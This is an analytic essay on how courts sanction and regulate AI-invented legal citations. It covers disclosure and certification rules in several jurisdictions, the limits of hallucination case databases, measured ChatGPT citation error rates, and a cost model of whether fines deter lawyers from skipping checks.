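### How officials fare next to private lawyers

The table pairs some of these officials with private lawyers who did roughly comparable things.

| Conduct | Public official | Private lawyer |
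|---|---|---|
| Approved work containing a colleague's unchecked AI output | Neals and Wingate: withdrew the rulings and answered a senator's letter | Lunsford (*Johnson*): reprimand, removal and bar referral |
| Relied on an invented case after a warning | Trial judge (*Contreras*): reversed on appeal | Feldman (*Flycatcher*): default judgment against his client, with fees to follow |
| Used unchecked AI output in a murder case | Leslie (*Payne*): six-month bar from one court, training, and discipline by her employer | Aarons (*Sandoval*): contempt, $5,000 and a disciplinary referral |
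| Cited invented cases in the English High Court | CPS lawyer (*Tobosaru*): internal review, with the apology accepted | Junior barrister (*Ayinde*): referral to the regulator |

None of these pairs is an exact match. Feldman repeatedly misled the court, and the barrister in *Ayinde* cited five invented cases, while the CPS cited two and promptly admitted the error. Still, Georgia treated its prosecutor about as severely as New Mexico treated Aarons, whereas the English courts have been gentler with the CPS than with the lawyers in *Ayinde*. The judges faced much milder consequences than anyone else. They had to redo the work or have an appeal court correct it, but no court penalised them.

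Lawyers supplied the false cases in *Shahid*, *Payne* and the two California appeals, but courts haven't excused lawyers on the ground that someone else supplied the citations. Cooper, the local counsel in *Lexos*, paid $1,000 for trusting other lawyers' citations in a brief he had read. A judge who signs a lawyer's draft without looking up the cases is doing much the same thing.

Judges can't be fined under Rule 11 because it covers people who present papers to a court, which judges don't do. The US Constitution forbids cutting a federal judge's pay, and judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings, so a litigant can't recover the cost of correcting one. These protections let judges decide unpopular cases without fear. They are much easier to defend when a judge decides what the law is than when a judge fails to confirm that a case exists, but it would be hard to penalise that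 failure without giving losing parties a new way to attack legal decisions.

An appeal can correct the ruling if the losing side notices the error and can afford to appeal. Anyone can also file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge. The regional council of judges that handles serious complaints can censure the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. But complaints about the merits of a ruling don't qualify, so the complainant would have to show that signing without checking was itself misconduct. States have similar bodies, such as Georgia's Judicial Qualifications Commission, and Land noted that nothing in *Payne* would affect any proceedings by that commission.

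Legislators can ask judges questions, as Grassley did in his letter to Wingate, which News From The States describes as a general inquiry and not a subpoena. In a speech reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley said that a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a junior colleague and that judges, too, are responsible for what they sign. He also worried that nobody might have found the errors if the parties had been poor or had no lawyers. His worry seems justified, since lawyers for well-resourced defendants reported the errors in both cases.

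### How an invented case can enter the law

When a judge relies on a fake case, later lawyers can cite the judge's ruling, which is real, for a rule that has no other basis. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks these cases, warned after *Tobosaru* that when a citation appears more than once, readers may assume somebody has already checked it.

The danger is smaller for an order like the one in *Shahid*, because a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts and few people outside the case will read it. Federal trial opinions circulate more widely, and Neals and Wingate both said they removed their rulings partly so that nobody would cite them.

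A court that exposes a fake case still has to be careful how it publishes the fake. When Westlaw and Lexis briefly added links to the watermarked copy of *Varghese* in the *Mata* opinion, they made an invented decision look like part of the database. An image replaced that copy, so people can read the fake without it appearing as searchable case law. Short references are harder to isolate. Land's opinion in *Payne* gives a full citation for *Bryant v. State*, a case that appears not to exist. Anyone who reads the footnote will see the warning, but software that only collects citations might collect this one without it.

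Watermarking the Neals and Wingate rulings would also have been better than removing them, because it would have discouraged lawyers from citing them while letting the public see what had gone wrong. A copy of Wingate's order survives in the court file as an exhibit to a later motion.

### Policies for courts' own use of AI

The federal courts issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, after both faulty rulings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes it as general suggestions for judges and staff. The guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI, recommends independently verifying everything AI generates, and states that judges and staff remain accountable for their work. It leaves them to consider whether to disclose AI use. The office also admitted that it doesn't systematically track, at the national level, what judges do about AI errors in lawyers' filings.

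California has gone somewhat further. Rule 10.430, adopted in 2025, requires every court that allows generative AI to have a policy on its use, including reasonable steps to verify the output. The rule covers court staff and judges' administrative work, but not judges' use of AI to decide cases. A separate standard gives similar but non-binding advice on that use.

Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI in research and drafting with a written one. This may help a little, although the intern had already ignored two policies. Wingate's changes look more useful. A second law clerk now reviews every draft independently, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final version.

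Policies about a court's own AI use would not have prevented the errors in *Shahid*, *Payne*, *Torres Campos* or *Contreras*, because lawyers supplied the false cases. Wingate's check could also catch false cases from lawyers if judges apply it to the orders lawyers draft for them.

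## Rules made in advance: disclosure, certification and verification

Checking proposed orders leaves judges to look for false citations after lawyers have submitted them. Many courts have tried to prevent false citations earlier, with rules for everyone who files. In December 2026, a lawyer might have to disclose AI use on the first page of a brief in a Dallas federal court, certify in Charlotte that they did not use AI to prepare it, and vouch for every citation in a Miami state court without mentioning AI.

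### One judge's certificate and its copies

On 30 May 2023, while the *Mata* lawyers were waiting for their sanctions hearing, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal trial court in Dallas published a standing order, a rule that applies to every case before him. It required lawyers to certify either that generative AI would not draft any of their filings, or that a person would check whatever it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Starr noted that AI systems, unlike lawyers, do not swear an oath.

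Other judges followed within days. In Chicago, Judge Gabriel Fuentes required parties to disclose their use of generative AI. In Philadelphia, Judge Michael Baylson's order covered AI of any kind, which, read literally, includes search engines.

Starr's wording spread to other courts. Shawnee County District Court's *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a Kansas local rule, directs filers to check AI text "using print reporters, traditional legal databases, or other reliable means", and gives Google Bard as an example of generative AI. Google dropped that name in February 2024, but the Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *In re* (2025) also mention Bard. The old name does no legal harm because it is only an example, but it suggests that the courts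 were copying each other more than looking at what filers actually used.

Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* and the law firm Ropes & Gray follow these orders. A reliable national total is hard to give because judges keep adding and withdrawing them. Fuentes has withdrawn his, calling it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. In June 2026 the Florida Supreme Court ended all local orders in the state.

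### What rules about AI add, and how filers get round them

The judges of the Western District of North Carolina came closest to a ban. Since June 2024 they have required every brief to include a certificate that AI did not help prepare it. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) attributes this requirement to a concern about reliability. But the certificate exempts AI built into Westlaw, Lexis and two other research services. A lawyer there can't use ChatGPT for research but can use the kind of Westlaw product that hallucinated on a third of the questions in a test by Magesh and colleagues.

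A ban on AI adds a new restriction, since lawyers' existing duties never prohibited a tool. It mostly restricts the lawyers who obey it, who give up uses of AI that carry little risk of a false citation. Other lawyers can use AI and sign the certification anyway, because the filer keeps the chat history and nobody has a reason to ask for it if the brief contains no errors. If the brief does cite an invented case, the judge can usually punish that without the ban.

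A disclosure rule requires filers to say whether they used AI. Starr's district now has one that applies in every judge's court. If a brief was prepared with generative AI, the filer must say so on the first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence", and the judge can order the filer to identify which parts. Unlike Rule 11, this gives the judge and the opponent a hint about where to look, but it doesn't require anyone to check anything.

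A disclosure notice becomes a weaker sign of invented citations as more people use AI. A detector flagged 18% of Shah and Levy's sample of federal complaints from early 2026, so if everyone followed the disclosure rule, nearly one complaint in five would carry the notice, and most of those presumably cite no invented case. A lawyer who used AI to shorten a few sentences also has to print the same notice as one who used it to write the whole brief, and may face the same suspicion.

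Disclosure rules also depend on what counts as AI. The Illinois order defines it as "any technology that simulates human intelligence", including systems that generate text, recommendations, predictions or decisions. That covers spelling checkers, which recommend corrections, and phone keyboards, which predict words. Few lawyers would think to disclose either, so most would breach any disclosure rule that used this definition.

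Proving a breach is as hard as it is under a ban, because someone has to show that the filer used AI. The Nebraska judges in *Prososki* and *Smith* never established that, even though the filings cited invented cases.

Disclosure makes more sense in narrower settings. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require it for AI-generated text, recordings and images in ex parte material. A judge may consider that material without hearing from the other side, and so can't count on an opponent to catch a fake.

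A certification rule requires filers to declare that somebody has checked the citations. In the *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, Judge Nina Wang of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado requires a certificate with every filing, "signed by all individuals who contributed to the drafting of the filing", whether or not AI was used. If AI drafted any of the filing, each signer must certify that a person reviewed that language for accuracy and that every citation refers to a real authority.

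The signature requirement is the useful part of Wang's order because it covers everyone who helped write the filing, while Rule 11 puts the duty on whoever signs it. Under the order, Reeves, the partner in *Johnson* who added ChatGPT's citations to a colleague's motions, would have had to sign a statement about them himself. This takes each contributor a minute or two per filing, including those who never use AI.

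A lawyer can easily evade a certification rule by pasting in the certificate and signing without checking, much as Cranford signed the motions in *Johnson*. If the filer admitted using AI, one invented case shows that the certificate was false, but if the filer denied it, the court must still establish that AI was used. Either way, a signed statement on this exact point makes it harder to plead an honest oversight, which helps in courts that require bad faith for sanctions.

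The order doesn't seem to have given Wang much extra power. According to Ropes & Gray's tracker, a self-represented plaintiff's continued misuse of AI in *Berg v. United Airlines* (October 2025) violated both Wang's practice standards and Rule 11.

### The rule the Fifth Circuit dropped

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later sanctioned Heather Hersh in *Fletcher*, nearly adopted a court-wide rule like Starr's. In November 2023 it proposed requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had used no generative AI program to prepare the document or that a human had checked any AI-generated text for accuracy.

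The court received 13 comments from judges, professors and practitioners. Elrod recounts that many commenters thought the rule unnecessary because existing rules already required lawyers to give courts accurate information. They pointed to Appellate Rule 46 and to Rule 11, though Rule 11 doesn't cover appeals. In June 2024 the court dropped the proposal and posted a notice reminding lawyers to review their filings. Several law scholars told Law360 that they agreed and hoped other courts would take note.

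In February 2026 Elrod called invented citations "a problem that is getting worse—not better". Her opinion lists 11 recent matters in which lawyers filed hallucinated material in trial courts within the circuit.

One of those 11 matters came from the Eastern District of Texas, which had its own AI rule at the time. The district later decided to revise that rule because it had seen "an increasing number of filings" with unverified AI content (quoted in Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*). The count rose in courts with and without AI rules, so the increase is weak evidence about whether such rules work or whether the court chose wrongly in 2024.

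In *Fletcher*, the rejected rule would have required Hersh to declare either that she had not used AI or that somebody had checked its output. That might have led her to check. If she had signed without checking, the judges would have had a false declaration from the start and would not have needed to search the case summaries on three free legal websites for her false quotations. They reached the same conclusion without the declaration, however, and fined her.

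### Florida, Texas and California turn to the citations

In 2026 three of the largest states began to regulate citations instead of AI. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), a pair of orders issued on 28 May, added to what people represent when they sign a document filed in the state's courts. Signers already represented that they had read the document and that, to the best of their knowledge, there were good grounds for it. They now also represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The amended rule applies to lawyers and to people without lawyers, and it doesn't mention AI.

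The new line also leaves out the phrase "to the best of the signer's knowledge". If the rule is read literally, an invented case breaches it however careful the signer was. That standard is harsher than Rule 11, which requires only a reasonable inquiry, though a Florida judge can choose not to impose sanctions. A breach would be very easy to prove, because someone would only have to look up the case. The judge would consider whether a chatbot wrote the citation, and what the signer believed, only when choosing a penalty.

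The wording is less clear about the errors that courts now see most, in which a brief gives the right name, volume and page for a real case but misdescribes what it decided. "Accurately cited" could be read to cover the description of the case or only the citation itself.

The second order bars Florida's courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. The justices called the orders several circuits had already issued reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" they had created. UNC Law Library attributes the amendment to the burden on court staff, though the court gives uniformity as the main reason in its own commentary. Local courts may still warn people about AI. Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit rescinded its own AI order four days later, in *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026).

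The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) proposes a more detailed rule. Anyone signing a filing would represent that they had verified its accuracy, "including that the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". On appeal, this would extend to citations to the trial record, so it would cover invented testimony like that in Aarons's murder appeal in New Mexico.

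The proposal would change Texas law more than the usual complaint about duplication suggests. The existing Rule 13 targets filings that are both groundless and brought in bad faith or to harass someone, so it arguably doesn't cover a brief with a decent argument and one invented case. Under the proposal, failing to verify would be a violation by itself. To balance this, the court would require proportionate sanctions. Before striking a filing, dismissing a case or holding the signer in contempt, a judge would have to try a milder sanction or explain why one wouldn't be enough.

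An official comment adds that the rule is not meant for disputes about how to interpret a case. Judges will have to decide what counts as interpretation. A generous reading of an ambiguous paragraph looks like interpretation, but Seth's use of *Liquid Dynamics* in *Lexos*, for the opposite of what the court had decided, looks like a fabricated holding.

The Supreme Court of Texas expected the amendments to take effect on 1 October 2026. In early September its *Rules Advisories* still listed only the preliminary approval, and in October Demir described the change as a proposal.

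California's proposed change is to the ethics rules for lawyers, so it wouldn't apply to people without lawyers. In August 2025 the state's supreme court directed the State Bar to consider putting its guidance on AI into those rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to the rule on candour, making it part of that duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and to ensure that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The comment mentions AI only as one possible source of a citation.

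The drafters first proposed telling lawyers, in a comment on competence, to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" regarding any AI output, according to the State Bar of California's summary. After public comments, they kept the reference to professional judgment but limited the explicit duty to verify to cited authorities. That seems sensible, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot for ten possible arguments and uses one shouldn't have to verify the other nine.

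Indisputably's *California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* argues that the comments create no new duties. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*, likewise describes the candour amendment as clarifying an obligation. The amendment may do slightly more than that. An unchecked citation filed in good faith has so far mostly counted as incompetence, and calling it a failure of candour treats it more like dishonesty. However, a comment can't remove the word "knowingly" from the rule. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists another round of consultation, open until 12 January 2027.

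### Making filers show the source

A filer can sign any of these declarations without opening the cited cases. Requiring the filer to attach or link to the source makes that harder. Federal Appellate Rule 32.1 already imposes a limited version of this duty. A party citing a federal decision that isn't in a publicly accessible database "must file and serve a copy of that opinion". The drafters had obscure rulings in mind, but the rule also suits invented cases, since they aren't in any database either.

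A link to an independent database is much harder to fake than an attachment. LoDuca and Schwartz attached excerpts of *Varghese* that ChatGPT had made up. In Ontario, lawyers link the authorities in their written arguments, usually to the free database CanLII. In May 2025, the judge in *Ko v Li*, an Ontario case, followed the links in a lawyer's argument and reached an error page and an unrelated case.

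Linking to a cited case takes a careful lawyer little extra work, because the lawyer has the case open anyway. It is harder where decisions are behind a paywall, and the free American databases have gaps, so a US rule would need to accept an attached copy as well. A filer can still link to a real case that doesn't support the point, but the opponent can then read it with one click, and nobody has to prove anything about AI.

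### Courts that still regulate AI

Other courts have taken the opposite approach to Florida's. The Tenth Circuit, which had fined Amarsingh in February 2026 over seven invented cases, proposed a certification rule in September. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report drawing on Reuters, the court's clerk acknowledged that lawyers must already check their filings, but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that nobody had checked.

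On 20 November, the US Court of Appeals for the 10th Circuit adopted a rule requiring lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). It is the first federal appeals court with such a rule. The penalties include treating the affected issue as waived, which is well targeted because the filer loses only the argument that the false citation supported.

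Connecticut's state judges also made their rule specific to AI. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a duty to verify AI-produced evidence as well as citations, with case-ending sanctions for those who flout it. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals added a rule on generative AI in its *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026).

| Where | What triggers the duty | What the filer must stand behind | Status |
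|---|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts | Any filing | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since 15 June 2026 |
| Texas state courts | Any filing | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed in June 2026, still a proposal in October |
| California lawyers | Citing authority to a court | Authorities are real, accurate and in context | Open for comment until 12 January 2027 |
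| Tenth Circuit | A filing that uses AI | A human verified the authorities and quotations | Adopted in November 2026, in force from the start of 2027 |
| Connecticut state courts | AI-produced citations or evidence | The filer verified them independently | Issued in June 2026 |

### Canada, New South Wales and England

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required parties to disclose AI-generated content with a declaration in the first paragraph of any litigation document that contains it. A revision in May 2024 clarified that no declaration is needed when AI only suggested changes to a person's own text. This avoids much of the difficulty of defining AI-generated content, though a lawyer who accepts 200 suggested changes may be unsure whether to declare the result. The court enforced the rule lightly in *Hussein v Canada* (2025), ordering an immigration lawyer to pay C$100 personally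 over undeclared AI use that had produced nonexistent cases.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, sets different limits for different documents. Under a practice note in force since February 2025, nobody may use generative AI to write the content of affidavits or witness statements, and experts need the court's permission to use it in their reports. Lawyers may use it for written submissions, but must verify that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. They can't rely only on another AI tool to do this, which rules out the method used by the lawyer in *Noland*, who checked ChatGPT's work with three other chatbots.

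In England, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, made a similar distinction in an interim report in February 2026. It proposed that legal arguments should need no AI declaration if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. Witness statements prepared for trial would need a declaration that AI had not generated the content.

It makes sense to have different rules for different kinds of document. Anyone can look up a precedent, so it matters little who or what first suggested it. A witness's memory can't be checked that way, and a chatbot that improves the wording of a statement may also change the evidence without leaving any trace. A rule about AI use is therefore justified for witness statements, but mostly not for citations.

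### Whether AI rules warn anyone

The best argument for naming AI in a rule is that people don't know it can invent citations. Rule 11 was written long before chatbots, and a lawyer who trusts ChatGPT as a search engine could read the rule carefully and still believe he had made a reasonable inquiry. Schwartz said he had not known that ChatGPT could make up a case. A certificate that mentioned invented citations would at least have alerted him to the possibility before he filed.

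By 2026 this argument had become much weaker for lawyers. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) notes that his colleagues at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had predicted in January that a U.S. lawyer would cite erroneous AI output that year and everyone would need reminding again. Such an error was by then easy to predict. Rollo filed false quotations even though he led his firm's AI training, so another warning would have taught him little.

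This argument still has some force for people without lawyers, but they are also the least likely to read a judge's standing order on a court website. A notice on the filing page would serve them better and would not require a special rule about AI. Florida's orders would allow such a notice.

The argument that these rules duplicate existing ones is only partly right. Wang's extra signatures and the Texas proposal both cover conduct that older rules arguably missed. Rules that only repeat the duty to check and add a question about AI have a less obvious benefit and a growing drawback. Word processors and search engines now generate text by default, so it is becoming hard for most filers to answer "no" truthfully when asked whether they used AI. Tying the duty to AI also lets lawyers dispute whether it applied at all. Under Florida's rule, a lawyer who denies using AI, like the one in *Prososki*,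 gains nothing from the denial.

For citations, Florida's approach therefore looks better than the Tenth Circuit's, preferably with a duty to link and the Texas wording on quotations and holdings. Courts that want to warn newcomers can use a notice, which is easier to update than a rule when chatbot names change.

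## Whether sanctions and rules reduce false citations

Courts have penalised people for invented citations since 2023 and have written rules about AI for nearly as long, yet the number of reported cases keeps rising. Many observers conclude that the penalties or the rules have failed. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Manasco concluded that small fines had failed. Rodriguez (2026), who teaches legal writing at Brooklyn Law School, writes that *Mata* should have been a cautionary tale but was followed by an "alarming rise" in fictitious filings by lawyers. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* blames the patchwork of rules and penalties, and calls for a single national rule that would be a stronger deterrent.

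They may be right, but the counts are poor evidence for it. The counts measure how often somebody catches a false citation and a court then writes about it, not how often people file one.

### How the record is made

Most of the figures come from Damien Charlotin's database. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal discusses AI use more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone isn't enough. As an exception, Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use, which he describes as a judgment call.

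| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | 160 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 3.0 |
| Late May 2026 | 1,522 | 5.3 |
| October 2026 | 2,203 | about 5 |

The list therefore grew no faster between May and October 2026 than in the previous five months. That could mean the problem has stopped accelerating, or that Charlotin is adding cases as fast as he can. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), he was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December, when he said it was "starting to feel a bit too much".

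Charlotin started the database in 2025 and is still adding earlier cases, which go back to *Mata* in June 2023. Demir reports that 1,264 of the 2,203 matters are from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years. But the database held only about 712 cases two days before the end of 2025, so roughly a quarter of the cases from before 2026 must have gone in after the year ended. The 2025 total shown in December was therefore much too low, and the 2026 total will presumably grow in the same way.

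The list also depends on who submits cases. Charlotin invites readers of *AI Hallucination Cases* to report any he has missed. The list credits an outside source for more than 20 of the 50 decisions dated 19 to 29 May 2026. It credits one person, Jesse Schaefer, for over half of those, and Courtready for all six Canadian decisions. If Courtready had stopped looking, the list might have shown no Canadian decisions for those 11 days, even if people there had filed just as many invented cases.

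People often misread the total as well. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) analyses the database's downloadable file, which then had 2,184 entries. The company, which sells legal AI, warns against describing these as 2,184 sanctions against lawyers. By its count, 885 of the United States entries involve people without lawyers and 587 involve lawyers, and many entries record a warning or no penalty. Some cases also appear twice. Three of the 50 decisions from May have a "(2)" after the name, which seems to mark a second ruling in the same case.

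Other lists use different rules for what they count. Lee's British collection of 100 entries includes disputed errors, and he cautions that an entry isn't necessarily a separate judgment. He provisionally assigns 64% of the entries to people without lawyers and 24% to employment tribunals. When he started writing about the subject in February 2025, he knew of two or three British cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). That count includes problems other than false citations, such as a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement. Because Lee and the Bureau counted different things, comparing their totals can't show a trend.

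National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) counts 138 Canadian decisions involving fictitious citations: seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 up to 13 April. In 102 of them, courts found or presumed that AI had produced the citations.

No official body keeps such a count in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* proposes that Congress require the federal courts' administrative office to publish totals of AI-related sanctions. Those totals would be more reliable than a count kept by one researcher and his correspondents. But they would measure sanctions rather than errors, so they would fall if courts stopped punishing people, even if false citations were just as common.

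### Who appears in it

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025) is the most detailed study of the lawyers in the database. It covers the American entries up to 7 October 2025, excluding 160 that involved people without lawyers. For the remaining 114, Pfefferkorn read the court orders and looked up each firm's size. The cases involved 129 firms or government offices, of which 90% were solo practices (65) or had between two and 25 lawyers (51). Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The false material came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%.

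The 90% figure doesn't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for many of the cases even if all lawyers made mistakes at the same rate. To tell whether 90% is high, we would need to know what share of all court filings small firms produce. Big firms may also have more people to catch errors before filing, although that did not prevent errors at Butler Snow, one of the firms she lists.

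The finding about tools is weaker still. Courts identified the tool in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Anthropic's Claude in five. Lawyers who used ChatGPT may be more or less willing to name it than those who used an expensive legal product. ChatGPT also probably has many more users, so the figures don't show which tools are less reliable.

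### How the count can rise while sanctions work

The number of cases that reach a database in a year is roughly a product of six things:

reported cases = filings × share that used AI × share of those nobody checked × share of those with a false citation × share caught × share a court wrote about

Sanctions and rules are mostly meant to reduce how often AI use leads to a false citation. Suppose they have halved that rate, while AI use has tripled and the chance that a false citation is both caught and written up has doubled. The number of recorded false citations would then triple (3 × ½ × 2), even though the sanctions had worked rather well.

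Growing AI use can't be the whole explanation for the rise in reported cases. Judging by the share of federal complaints that Shah and Levy's detector flagged, AI use roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025 and rose by about another 70% by early 2026. By Vaquill AI's count, American decisions involving lawyers rose nearly fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. They reached 361 by 10 October 2026, a pace of about 466 a year, which is slightly more than double the 2025 total. Reported cases therefore grew about five times as fast as AI use in the first period and about 1.3 times as fast in the second. The comparison is crude, because the detector covered only complaints, including those filed by people without lawyers, while the decisions involve lawyers and any kind of filing. Still, something besides AI use must have changed a lot around 2025.

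One possible explanation for the growth in recorded cases is that people got better at catching false citations. Opponents have learned that they can recover fees for exposing them, and they now have more to lose by staying quiet. ABA Journal reports that judges are increasingly frustrated with lawyers who don't point out an opponent's fake citations, and that in at least two cases judges refused such lawyers fees or other relief. These refusals seem to have started with *Noland* in September 2025. Charlotin has also built a citation checker. Each of these changes adds cases to the record even if the number of false citations filed stays the same.

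Other factors could make the count too low. As invented cases become familiar, a judge may disregard one in a footnote or strike it without mentioning AI, and the decision won't meet Charlotin's rule for inclusion. Better tools may also produce errors that are harder to spot. The record therefore doesn't give a reliable upper or lower bound on the trend.

Only the number of filings and, roughly, the use of AI have been measured over time in American federal courts. Nobody counts the AI drafts that lawyers checked and corrected before filing, where a successful deterrent would have its effect, or the errors that everyone missed. The available evidence supports only the conclusion that sanctions have not eliminated false citations or reduced them enough to outweigh everything else that changed.

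### How often the models invent cases

There would be less need for deterrence if newer models had stopped inventing cases. Liu and colleagues tested whether they had, using eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default model in the free version, so the test is more relevant to self-represented litigants than a test of the most expensive models would be. The researchers gave each model the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, and checked more than 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener and Westlaw.

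A citation counted as false if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. About 25% of the early models' citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, and then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. That increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

Two further findings make the improvement since 2023 look smaller. Newer models put more citations in each document, which partly offsets their lower error rate per citation. They also cite less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited over 500 times by other decisions, while for the GPT-4o models the median was as low as 105. Lawyers are more likely to recognise a well-known case and notice errors about it.

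These rates leave out real cases that don't support the point, so the true share of bad citations is higher. But prompts that resemble the worst filings probably produce more errors than ordinary use does. The newest model in the experiment is from late 2025, so the figures shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. Demir tested newer models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, but asked them to choose among listed holdings, which doesn't measure how often they would invent a case in a brief. No comparable rate for 2026 models seems to exist.

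### What a fine is worth to someone deciding whether to check

Imagine a lawyer with an AI draft that contains 20 citations, who is wondering whether to read the cases. If each citation is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that the draft contains at least one false citation is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^20

At the 6.57% rate, *q* is 74%. At 1.23%, it is 22%.

Now assume that reading each case takes ten minutes and that the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so that checking costs $1,000. Assume also a fine of $2,500. That is a fairly typical amount. Langham (2026) counts 58 cases with monetary sanctions in 2026, of which 26 were between $1,000 and $5,000, and Vaquill AI puts the median dollar penalty in the database at $3,000. A lawyer who cares only about money will check if

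q × d × $2,500 > $1,000

where *d* is the chance that a false citation, once filed, leads to the fine. At the higher error rate, *d* has to exceed 54%. At the lower one it would have to exceed 182%, which is impossible. Even if every unchecked draft contained a false citation, the fine alone would deter only if courts caught and fined more than 40% of the offenders.

Lawyers lose more than the fine. The table adds other losses, again with assumed amounts, and each row is calculated as if a lawyer who is caught suffers every loss in it. The suspension figure is based on the 90 days that Zachariah Crabill served in Colorado and an assumed income of $150,000 a year.

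| What a caught lawyer loses | Total | Needed chance of being caught, 6.57% error rate | Needed chance, 1.23% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $2,500 | 54% | Cannot deter |
| Fine and $7,500 of the opponent's fees | $10,000 | 13% | 46% |
| The above and a client worth $15,000 | $25,000 | 5% | 18% |
| The above and a 90-day suspension | $62,000 | 2% | 7% |

The fine is thus the least important part of the penalty for most lawyers. Fee awards, lost clients and bad publicity can matter much more. The last row overstates the expected loss from suspension, because few lawyers who are caught are suspended. If one in 20 were, the expected loss would be about $1,850, not $37,000.

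Bloomberg Law quotes Pfefferkorn's suggestion that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers take notice. If lawyers respond to the expected fine, which is its size times the chance of being caught, doubling either has the same effect. Catching more people seems better, though, because a ruinous fine punishes a few lawyers for something many others got away with, and a solo practitioner may not be able to pay it.

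A more reliable model makes the fine a weaker deterrent, because the lawyer is less likely to be caught over any one draft. This is not necessarily a bad outcome, since fewer errors get through, but courts can't expect today's penalties to keep people checking as the tools improve. Longer drafts make the fine a stronger deterrent. At the 1.23% rate, the chance of at least one false citation rises from 22% with 20 citations to 39% with 40.

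The cost of checking matters just as much. Looking up whether a case exists takes perhaps a minute, so 20 look-ups would cost about $100. The same $2,500 fine then deters if the chance of being caught is above 5% at the higher error rate, or 18% at the lower. A modest fine may therefore be enough to get lawyers to look up their cases but not to read them. Filings would then contain fewer invented cases but still misdescribe real ones, which is roughly the shift that recent rulings describe. Better models would cause the same shift, so it doesn't prove that fines work.

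The calculation leaves out several things:

- Errors probably cluster, because a model that has no real case for one awkward point will invent several. For the same average error rate, fewer drafts then contain an error, and deterrence is weaker.
- Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge clients for checking. Lawyers on a fixed or contingent fee can't, so the same fine deters them less.
- Someone who doesn't know that AI can invent a case thinks *q* is zero, and no fine will make that person check.
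- Most lawyers would be ashamed to mislead a court and don't decide this with a calculator.

The deterrence model fits people without lawyers least well. They may not know how to check a case, and those who sue only once have probably never heard of the fines.

### Lawyers who do it again

Deterrence has two targets: the person punished, and everyone else who hears about it. Repeat offenders are evidence about the first.

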